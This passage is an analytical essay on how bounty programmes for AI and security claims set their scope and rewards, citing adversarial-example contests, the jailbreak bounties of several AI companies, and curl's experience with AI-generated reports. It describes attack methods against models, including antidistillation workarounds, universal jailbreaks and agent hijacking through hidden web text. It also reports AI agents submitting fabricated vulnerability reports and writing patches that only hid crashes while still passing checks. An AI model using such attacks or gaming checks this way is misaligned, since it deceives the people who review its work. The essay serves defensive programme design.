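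They also attacked the digit classifier from Madry's lab, which nobody had yet broken under its own rules. They changed only the background and left every pixel near the digit alone, so people could still read it easily. The classifier was wrong every time. A cruder attack drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no access to the model and took a median of six attempts. A ball large enough to include these pictures would also include pictures of other digits.

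In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made models less accurate on ordinary pictures, and so more vulnerable to this attack than a model with no defence. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, dissented in the paper because he thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find one easily and reproduce it at will. A drafter can accept both views by publishing the model's error rate on ordinary pictures next to the guarantee and not paying for those errors one by one.

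Hardware has the same difficulty. Gruss's talk *Every Threat Model is Wrong* (Graz University of Technology) discusses confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to protect a customer's data even from whoever runs the computer. Suppose a program inside one checks a six-digit login code digit by digit and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can observe the processor's steps learns how many digits were right, and needs at most 60 guesses instead of a million. Gruss quotes a typical vendor's reply, "not part of our threat model", then objects that the attack still works and asks what to do about it.

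Gruss goes on to call the phrase "not in the threat model" almost nonsensical. An adjudicator can't go that far, because a claim with no threat model is often impossible to falsify, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out. But Gruss also suggests in the talk that designers split the threat model into two lists, one of threats they aim to defend against and one of threats they don't yet know how to handle. A bounty page could print both lists.

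The other argument for broad rules is that a claimant who chooses the scope can choose one that is easy to defend. The antidistillation case shows how this can happen without bad intent. Designers of such defences have mostly tested them against an attacker who asks each question once and trains a student on the unaltered answers. Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 maths questions as the original test, but made the attacker slightly less naive in three ways.

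- They deleted repetitive passages from the teacher's answers before training. This took no extra questions, and it made the answers useful to the student even at strengths where the original attacker would have done better without them.
- They let the attacker ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings.
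- They made the teacher begin every answer with the word "First". This added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the student recovered almost completely at all five settings.

The defence came with no proof, but suppose its designers had offered a bounty on the claim that, at the stronger settings, an attacker who asks each question once gains nothing from the answers. The deleted passages would refute that claim, unless the designers had ruled out any editing in advance. The extra queries and the forced first word would only reveal gaps in what the claim covers. Whether the forced first word matters depends on the product. DeepSeek lets customers write the start of an answer, while Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

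Libon and colleagues offer a useful test for whether a query limit is too tight. The defence also spoils some answers for honest customers, who will ask again until they get a right one, so an attacker should have at least as many queries as such a customer would need. A bounty's rules likewise shouldn't forbid finders to do anything that ordinary customers can do with the product. Libon and colleagues also recommend testing a defence behind the interface that customers will actually use, and retesting it whenever that interface changes.

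### A contest open to any picture

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed about the broadest contest that people could still judge. A defender submits a program that looks at a picture and either answers "bird" or "bicycle" or gives no answer. An attacker, who has the complete program, submits pictures. The program loses if it gives the wrong answer to even one picture that people find unmistakable. Attackers could photograph real birds, render birds with 3D software, edit pictures or generate them with another model, according to Google's announcement of the contest, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018).

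Brown and colleagues explained why they abandoned the usual limits by estimating what share of all possible pictures lies within a standard L-infinity ball around any picture in the ImageNet test set. They give an upper bound of one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, but their formula gives a far smaller share, about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Neither figure is a good argument for broad rules, because almost all possible pictures are random noise that no attacker would submit.

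When attacks aren't confined to a ball around a labelled picture, somebody has to decide what each new picture shows. Under the rules, at least three people judge each picture, and the organisers reject it unless all of them are certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. A defender who finds an accepted picture ambiguous can appeal to a review board, whose members can't win prizes.

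A program that never answered would never be wrong, so the rules also require correct answers on most ordinary pictures. The main text requires 80% accuracy on a private collection of them, while the appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the collection and lets the program abstain on the rest. A program that answered everything and got a fifth wrong would pass the first test and fail the second. The discrepancy would have done little harm here, since an attacker could break such a program with ordinary photographs, but in most bounties it would lead to an argument.

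The organisers planned to split the prize pool equally between defenders and attackers. The first program to survive for 90 days after they offered a prize for breaking it would win the defenders' half. Attackers would share the other half in small prizes, one for each program broken. Before paying a defender, the review board would recheck every rejected picture, in case the labellers had wrongly turned down a successful attack.

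Even these rules have a limited scope, set mostly by the instructions to the labellers. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half the picture, with no part covered or cut off by the edge, and it can't be a toy or a painting. A bicycle half hidden behind a parked van would not count, although a car's software should recognise one. Brown and colleagues needed such exclusions to get unanimous labels, so the contest allowed a broad choice of attacks but only on a very narrow task.

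The full contest seems never to have begun. The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and promised to open the full contest once somebody had conclusively beaten them. Two of the attacks make limited changes to pixels, and the third shifts and rotates the picture. On the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an ordinary model scores 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scores 100% against all three. The organisers wrote on the page that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest. That notice was still there in November 2025, and the page listed no results from a later phase.

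The page gives no reason for the delay. Money may have been one reason, because the design needed several people to label every picture, each team could submit ten pictures a day, and Brown and colleagues had already written that they could not afford a prize for every defence. Or the organisers may have moved on to other work. Either way, the contest provides no evidence on whether a bounty with such broad rules would work.

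The warm-up shows the risk of testing a defence only against a fixed list of attacks, a rule narrower than any threat model. Brown and colleagues wrote a worthless defence, a few lines long, that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to each picture and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1. One attack moves along the boundary between two answers, which the noise kept shifting. The other measures small changes in confidence, which the rounding hid. An attacker who knew about either trick could have got around it. A bounty should therefore limit what an attacker may change and leave the method open.

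### What AI companies pay for now

The large AI companies have settled on scopes that are narrow in subject but leave much to the company's discretion. OpenAI has rewritten its biology bounty twice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required participants to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, starting from an empty chat and without triggering moderation. Doing it with several prompts earned a smaller prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, all on biology, dropped the prize for several prompts, and covered the model only in one product, Codex Desktop. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

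Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for other kinds of harm, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a customer's AI agent. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, but OpenAI (2026) will consider unlisted flaws case by case. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* is closer to an ordinary software bounty, with prices set by type of flaw and a long list of exclusions.

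| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, GPT-5 (2025) | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | $25,000, or $10,000 with several prompts | Smaller awards for partial success |
| OpenAI, biology, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | One prompt that gets answers to all five questions, in Codex Desktop | $25,000 | Smaller awards for partial success |
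| OpenAI, biology, since July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, for GPT-5.6 alone after 27 July | $50,000 | Smaller awards for partial success |
| OpenAI, safety, since March 2026 | Listed harms; hijacking an agent must work at least half the time | Not given in the announcement | Whether an unlisted flaw qualifies |
| Anthropic, since March 2026 | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Up to $35,000 | Whether the answers are harmful enough |
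| Microsoft, Copilot | Technical flaws of at least moderate severity | $30,000, or more in special cases | Whether an exclusion applies |

OpenAI's requirement of one prompt that works from an empty chat would have prevented the argument over the borderline entry in Anthropic's 2025 contest. But it also means nobody can be sure of a reward for a method that needs a different prompt for each question, even though that method still extracts the forbidden information. The GPT-5 terms covered this case with the $10,000 prize. Dropping that prize narrowed the scope, which the headline reward doesn't show.

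Anthropic's terms have moved in a similar direction. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in several high-risk fields, including chemistry and biology. It raised the limit to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The limit is now $35,000, but only biological questions count. Anthropic may have good reasons for concentrating on biology, but a reader who sees only the larger sum could think the company is promising more, when the bounty covers fewer fields.

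Anthropic grades answers with an internal rubric and decides according to its "sole criteria and discretion". Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's biology bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense when the evidence is instructions for making a pathogen, but it prevents a participant whose report is rejected from asking the public for a second opinion. An outside appeal therefore matters most in these programmes.

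The case-by-case clause in OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest to a reward for gaps. It requires that the flaw lead directly to harm for users and that there be specific steps OpenAI could take to fix it. The first condition is reasonable. The second excludes threats that nobody knows how to handle, which Gruss wanted listed separately and which customers may most need to hear about.

Microsoft's bounty has one clear exclusion and one useless one. Microsoft does not normally pay for injected instructions that affect nobody except the attacker, and a finder can check that before starting work. It also excludes any type of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", but an outsider can't know what Microsoft is investigating. A finder could spend a month on a serious flaw and then learn that the company had already been discussing that category internally. Under the rule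 that only published assumptions count, an adjudicator should ignore this exclusion unless Microsoft publishes a list of what it is investigating.

Microsoft keeps a public history of changes to its bounty programme, which most programmes do not. It shows, for instance, that Microsoft began paying for moderate-severity flaws in February 2025 and removed a category called "model manipulation" that September. The most recent entry, from April 2026, concerns only the instructions for setting up a test account. Changes to OpenAI's biology terms are harder to track from outside. After July 2026, OpenAI promised to tell its participants about changes in scope, but did not promise to tell anyone else.

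In November 2026, OpenAI raised the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings in its separate security bounty. The maximum for an exceptional finding stayed at $100,000, but new bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the new rates also apply to reports still waiting for a decision, and that OpenAI will make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. OpenAI handled this change especially well because it gave finders no reason to hold back a report in the hope of better terms.

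Most of these companies also accept reports that they won't pay for. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty but gives an email address for them. Microsoft does not pay for harmful content under its Copilot bounty, but its reporting form has a category for "AI derived harm". An unpaid route takes little effort to run and is much better than none, though a finder who gets no reply may not report again.

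A scope can also be graded. In July 2026, alongside its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of which hacking tasks its classifiers are meant to block and which they are not, and a draft scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale because the industry has no consistent way of judging jailbreaks.

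Any bounty could borrow the scale's rule that the four scores set a minimum, which discretion can raise but never lower. The protection is only partial, because Anthropic also assigns the four scores. The first score also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores 0. A bounty that uses such a scale should fix the score as of the day the report arrives, or a slow review could cost the finder money.

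### A model scope clause

The arguments for narrow and broad rules conflict only if every accepted report leads to the same verdict and prize. A claimant can keep the guarantee narrow, so that a counterexample is easy to recognise, and accept reports of gaps under a broader rule. The clause below does this for the airport software in the earlier example, which issues deterministic certificates for X-ray pictures of baggage. It assumes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

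> 1. The company guarantees that if version 4.2 of its software certifies its answer for a picture, it gives the same answer for every picture at an L2 distance of less than 0.64. The guarantee applies on the computers listed below.
> 2. Every colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Two pictures are close enough if the squares of the differences between their values add up to 26,634 or less.
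> 3. Finders may choose both pictures freely, and neither has to show baggage. They receive the complete program and may use any method.
> 4. The main prize goes to the first finder who submits two such pictures with different answers, at least one of them certified. An adjudicator independent of the company runs both pictures ten times on a listed computer, and one failure is enough. A missing certificate does not count as a different answer.
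> 5. The company assumes that the processor and the operating system work as their makers describe, and that nobody has altered the program or its memory. It assumes nothing else.
> 6. The main prize does not cover pictures that are further apart than the limit, for example because someone turned the bag or changed the lighting. It also does not cover certified answers that were wrong from the start, pictures without a certificate, or failures of the assumptions in paragraph 5.
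> 7. Airports use this software to keep banned items off planes. Anyone who finds another way to get a banned item past it, including any way listed in paragraph 6, can report it on the same form. Within 14 days, the adjudicator decides whether the report reveals a gap and gives reasons in writing. The company pays for gaps from a separate fund.
> 8. The company lists every confirmed gap on this page, including those it cannot fix, but leaves out details that would help a smuggler. Finders may publish their reports after 90 days.
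> 9. Each version of these rules is dated. A finder works under the version in force on the day they started, unless a later one is more favourable to them.

The number in paragraph 2 comes from the radius. On the scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 becomes 0.64 × 255 = 163.2, and its square is 26,634.24. Sums of whole numbers involve no rounding, so any two computers will get the same result when checking whether a pair of pictures is close enough. Under paragraph 5, the company bears the risk of rounding inside the network, because it chose the computers and wrote the software.

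Finders may choose both pictures, including random noise that an airport will never scan, because the guarantee covers every certified picture. A counterexample made of noise shows that the proof or the program contains an error, which might also affect real bags. A company that wants to promise less can restrict paragraph 1 to pictures from its own scanners, but it then needs a way to tell which pictures those are.

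Under these rules, Ben wins the main prize for turning a certified "umbrella" into "walking stick". Ana reports her knife under paragraph 7, as does anyone who hides a knife with a Shadow Attack. None of them has to prove what airports rely on the software for, because the company has written it down. That sentence about banned items also limits the broad part of the clause, so a finder who gets the software to confuse two kinds of umbrella from a different angle has no claim on either fund.

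The fourth paragraph must be different for a certificate from randomized smoothing, because the method allows a false certificate up to 0.1% of the time. The adjudicator could certify the finder's first picture 10,000 times with fresh noise and count how often the certificate wrongly covers the second picture. Ten false certificates would be consistent with the claim. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million, so the rules could set the threshold at 30. At the speed quoted earlier for ImageNet, the test would take more than 300 GPU-hours, and the rules should specify who pays for them.

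## Paying finders for gaps in the specification

The model clause for the airport software promises to pay for gaps from a separate fund, but it doesn't name an amount. Finders have limited time and tend to spend it where the pay is best, so whether anyone looks for gaps depends largely on the amount.

### How a prize directs the search

Take an invented example. A finder has one free week. If they spend it on the proof, they have a 2% chance of finding a counterexample, which wins $50,000. If they spend it looking for gaps, they have a 20% chance of finding one, which wins g. Their average earnings for the week are

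counterexample: 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

gap: 0.20 × g

Looking for gaps is the better use of the week only if g, the payment for a gap, exceeds $5,000. If the company pays nothing for gaps, the finder works on the proof, even though they are ten times as likely to find a gap.

Finders differ in their chances of success, so g doesn't have to be set as precisely as this suggests. Someone who reads proofs for a living might have a 4% chance of finding a counterexample and a 10% chance of finding a gap, and would switch to looking for gaps only if g were more than $20,000. A former baggage inspector with chances of 0.5% and 30% would switch for about $830. If g is $5,000, the first will keep working on the proof and the second will look for gaps, which is probably what the company wants. At $25,000, all three finders would look for gaps.

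Economists have studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to encourage curiosity. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

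A bounty that pays only for counterexamples rewards the measurable task, because a computer can check a counterexample, whereas confirming a gap takes judgement. The company could also pay a fixed wage for finding gaps. If it hires the finder at $1,000 a week and gets a gap about one week in five, each gap costs about $5,000, the same as the lowest prize that would have attracted the finder. A hired finder has no reason to send in doubtful reports, but also has less reason to work hard, and the company gets ideas only from people it thought of hiring.

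### What it costs to sort the reports

The company also has to read the reports finders send. Suppose each report takes $150 of an expert's time, which is again an invented figure. If 5% of reports are valid, the company reads 20 for every valid gap, so each valid gap costs g plus $3,000. If 1% are valid, each valid gap costs g plus $15,000.

AI agents could greatly reduce the share of reports that are valid. If an agent can produce a report for $2 and a valid one wins $5,000, submitting a report is profitable on average whenever its chance of being valid is above 0.04%. At that rate, the company would spend $375,000 reading 2,500 reports for each valid gap.

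A deposit that finders get back only if their report is valid changes this calculation. With a $150 deposit, the same report needs about a 3% chance of being valid to be worth sending. The deposit also equals the cost of reading a report, so people who send invalid reports cover that cost. A careful finder who sends one mistaken report for every valid one would need a slightly larger prize, $5,150 instead of $5,000. But deposits turn away people with little money, and a company makes money from each deposit it keeps, which is another reason to have an outsider rule on validity.

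A cap on the number of reports per finder works only if finders can tell their good reports from their bad ones. Suppose an agent has produced 100 reports, five of them valid, and the cap is ten. If its owner picks the ten most promising and three are valid, sorting costs $500 per valid gap. If the owner picks at random, sorting costs an average of $3,000 per valid gap, the same as without a cap, although the total bill is 90% lower. Finders can also get around a cap by opening more accounts.

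The company could instead require a demonstration of harm, such as a scan that the software passes even though the bag contains a knife. Say a program replays all 100 demonstrations for $5 each and 80 fail. An expert reads the other 20, which include four of the five valid gaps. The fifth goes unreported because its finder couldn't demonstrate it. Checking costs $875 per valid gap reported. If the demonstration takes the finder an extra day, worth $200 to them, the prize has to rise to $5,200.

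| Measure (invented figures, 100 reports, five valid) | Valid gaps the company receives | Sorting cost per valid gap | Lowest prize that attracts the careful finder | Total per gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Deposit of $150 | 5 | $150 | $5,150 | $5,300 |
| Cap of ten, well chosen | 3 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| Demonstration of harm | 4 | $875 | $5,200 | $6,075 |

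The deposit looks best in the table partly because enough of the bulk sender's reports are valid to make submitting them worth the risk. If only one report in 100 were valid, the sender would lose about $9,700 by submitting them all and would probably send none, so the company would not learn about the valid one.

A strict requirement to show harm would also have excluded the wrong rounding constant in libcrux's ML-KEM specification, which was a gap even though it hurt no user. For formal specifications, the rules could therefore also accept a program that satisfies the specification and still does the harm. A proof checker can confirm that the program satisfies the specification without human review.

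### Why curl stopped paying

The curl project is the best-documented recent case of the work of sorting reports overwhelming a bounty. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) announced that the bounty, which began in 2019, would stop at the end of January. He called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

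Many of the reports were AI-generated and worthless. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examine one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session. They also describe the strain on maintainers of answering "This isn't real" many times a day.

After curl stopped paying rewards, the junk reports stopped, but other reports kept coming. Curl tried taking reports on GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, and nearly all the reporters had used AI.

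Ending the bounty may not be what fixed the quality problem, because AI tools were improving quickly in the same months, and people who sent nonsense in 2025 may have had better tools by spring. The figures are better evidence about volume. They show that many people will search a famous program without pay once searching takes little effort.

Stenberg says in his slides that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. The $150 in the example above is therefore optimistic for software like curl. If an assessment takes a day that costs $800 and 16% of reports are valid, assessment alone costs $5,000 per vulnerability.

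In November, a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, so 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems. Of the other four, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed.

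A company that pays for gaps will also have to choose whether to measure its cost per real problem or per vulnerability. At $150 a report, that batch would have cost about $165 per real problem but $1,350 per vulnerability. Agents are good at finding odd cases that the text of a specification allows, but much worse at judging whether anyone relied on the text to exclude them.

Curl's maintainers also tried accepting no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and says no commercial user was worried enough to buy a support contract. But he could not yet say whether attackers had benefited. A claimant could accept reports of gaps only in certain months, though finders would then save up their reports, and many would be duplicates.

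By October the curl team was getting about ten new reports a day, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). It also limited each contributor to two open code proposals because of a surge in AI-written ones. From 26 October, curl handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly more time. He also wants to decline more reports about combinations of options that no real application uses. Curl can't refuse every minor report, because a finder can appeal to the CVE programme, the international register of vulnerabilities, and someone else will then register the vulnerability.

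### What to settle in advance

A written rule could resolve many such reports with less work than arguing each one afresh. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a judge settles afterwards. "No faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive carefully" is a standard. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

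Suppose a company spends $3,000 working out a rule for scans of a knife seen edge-on, and the rule saves $100 in arguments over each report. The company recovers the cost after 30 reports. If it gets two such reports a year, it should leave them to the adjudicator, but if reports arrived at curl's October rate, it would recover the cost in three days. Cheap AI search strengthens the case for detailed rules because it increases the number of reports.

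However, nobody can write a rule for a gap that nobody has thought of, so a judge has to assess the first report of each kind under a broad standard, such as whether the gap lets a banned item past the scanner. The company can then turn the ruling into a rule by listing the gap and refusing to pay for it again. Kaplow also warns against confusing when a decision is made with how detailed it is, since a rule written in advance can be crude and a ruling after the event can be very precise.

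Some evidence suggests that clear rules help. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the rules of 111 HackerOne programmes as they stood in January 2016. Programmes with longer rules had fixed more bugs. In their simplest statistical model, which covered 54 programmes, 100 extra words were associated with 18 more bugs fixed. Most of that association disappeared in a model that also included what the rules covered. In that model, a clause on whether finders may publish was associated with about 60 more bugs fixed, and a clause on duplicate reports with about 47 more. Only ten of the 111 programmes had clauses on publication, duplicates and legal action.

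These are correlations in a small sample, and they may arise because companies that take their bounties seriously both write better rules and fix more bugs. The result for duplicates is still worth acting on, because finders who run the same AI model will often find the same gap. Google's bounty received more duplicates than valid reports even before such tools existed.

Laszka and colleagues also cite estimates that between 35% and 55% of reports on bounty platforms were invalid. They suggest that listing ineligible vulnerabilities in advance can reduce the work of processing such reports. The figures for curl in 2026 were worse than those for any of these platforms.

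### Unplanted bugs in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had to decide in advance how to reward unexpected finds in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for security flaws and repaired them without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, but real software also contains flaws that nobody planted.

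According to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's account of its system, when the task was to search a whole program, an unplanted flaw earned points if the system submitted an input that triggered it. When the task was to check a recent change, flaws in the older code earned nothing. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the contest, reports that eight challenges contained no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only with unplanted ones.

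DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 unplanted flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues, who include some of the organisers, later counted 25 unplanted flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. By their count, nearly a third of the distinct flaws the systems found were unplanted. If the organisers had rewarded only planted flaws, teams would have earned nothing for the finds most useful to the public.

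An unplanted flaw differs somewhat from a specification gap, because the organisers could confirm it as they would a planted flaw, by running the input and seeing whether the program failed. No such test exists for whether airports relied on a certificate to catch turned knives. DARPA's rule is therefore a good model for gaps that a finder can demonstrate mechanically, but it is little help with others.

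The contest also gives an idea of what automated search costs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 for each successful submission. Dividing the whole sum among the 25 unplanted flaws gives about $14,400 each, but that overstates their cost because the same money also found the 54 planted ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so a prize of $5,000 per gap could soon be well above what the search costs, if it isn't already.

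To discourage careless submissions, the organisers reduced a team's score on each challenge according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that a system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. The last two figures fit a formula in which a team with accuracy r keeps 1 − (1 − r)⁴ of its points. Under that formula, a finder with 5% accuracy would keep 19% of each prize, or about $930 of $5,000.

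This penalty cost Theori second place and $1.5 million in prize money, because its system scored more than Trail of Bits' before the penalty and less after it. Unlike a deposit, the penalty requires no money upfront, so it is easier on finders with little money. But it depends on a reliable record of who submitted what. DARPA knew all seven teams, whereas in an open bounty someone with a bad record can register under a new name.

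Floods can also happen by accident. After a central component crashed, one finalist's system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, and nothing else. A scoring formula can instead reward doing nothing. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge scored entries partly on keeping services running, and *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) recounts a competitor's simulation of it in which an entry that did nothing would have come third.

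### Four ways to reward a gap

A claimant can pay nothing and still receive reports, as curl does, at least for software that everyone uses and can inspect. Unpaid finders include ordinary users, people trying out a new tool, and researchers who want public credit. The desire for credit gives researchers a reason to exaggerate, and Stenberg considers it almost unheard of for one to understate a problem. AI agents greatly increase the amount of unpaid searching, but they can't examine an airport scanner that few outsiders can buy. A claimant who refuses to pay also loses the chance to divert some hackers from attacking to reporting, as a bounty can. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a mathematical model of bounties, includes this effect, though it also finds that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company.

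With a discretionary award, the company decides after a gap is reported whether to pay for it and how much, as OpenAI does under its case-by-case clause. This attracts finders who trust the company. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of getting $10,000 should treat it like a certain $5,000, so a company with a reputation for stinginess has to offer more to get the same work. Finders can game the award by exaggerating their reports or taking disputes to the press, and companies can game it by paying as little as possible. An advantage of discretion is that if agents make some kind of gap trivial to find, the company can reduce its awards immediately without rewriting any rules. But a finder who has spent a month on such a gap bears the loss, and unannounced awards, such as Anthropic's extra prizes in 2025, don't motivate anyone to search.

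A separate gap prize with a published amount lets finders do the calculation at the start of this section before they begin work. The obvious way to game it is to split one gap into many. An agent could turn the knife by 10, 20 and 30 degrees and claim three prizes, or try more angles and claim thousands. The rules should therefore allow one prize per cause, counting all gaps that the same repair would remove as one cause. They must also exclude staff and their associates, because an employee who knows of a gap could tip off a friend.

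Cheap search affects how large the prize must be. If ten finders run the same model and all find the same gap, only one collects, and each one's chance of collecting falls from 20% to 2%. The prize would have to be ten times as large to attract them, unless the model also cuts the cost of searching to a tenth. The company also can't set the prize once and leave it. According to Laszka and colleagues' summary, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that rewards do not keep up with the growing difficulty of finding bugs in an old programme, and that hackers tend to move to new ones. A company could raise the prize while no one finds a new gap in the current version, and lower it again when a more capable model comes out.

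The fourth design rewards people for improving the specification. Certora, a company that makes verification tools for smart contracts, has run contests in which participants write formal properties and earn money based partly on how many deliberately inserted bugs those properties catch. Such a prize attracts people who can write proofs, and it pays them for fixing gaps as well as reporting them. For lean-zip, it would go to whoever stated and proved what the program does with any archive, including a malicious one.

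Counting the inserted bugs that a property catches is objective but easy to game. A participant could submit a property requiring the program's output to match that of the current program. This would catch every inserted bug that changes an output, but it would also accept every existing mistake. The organisers can counter this by mixing in harmless rewrites and a few corrected mistakes, which a good property has to accept. They should also keep the inserted bugs secret, or an agent will write one narrow property for each. Even then, the count covers only the kinds of bug the organisers thought to insert.

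AI agents probably help this design more than the others, because they can write both the property and its proof, and a machine can reject a bad proof at almost no cost. People still have to decide whether the property is the right one. When Zhang and colleagues tested two AI coding agents on the planted flaws, experts found that between 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did. Reviewing each agent's patches took one person about a week. Proposed specifications are likely to need at least as much care, so the prize has to be large enough, and rare enough, to justify the review.

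A company that paid only for finished repairs would give finders a reason to keep a gap secret while they worked on the proof, and someone else could exploit it in the meantime. The gap prize should therefore be due as soon as the adjudicator confirms the gap, and the specification prize should then be open to everyone.
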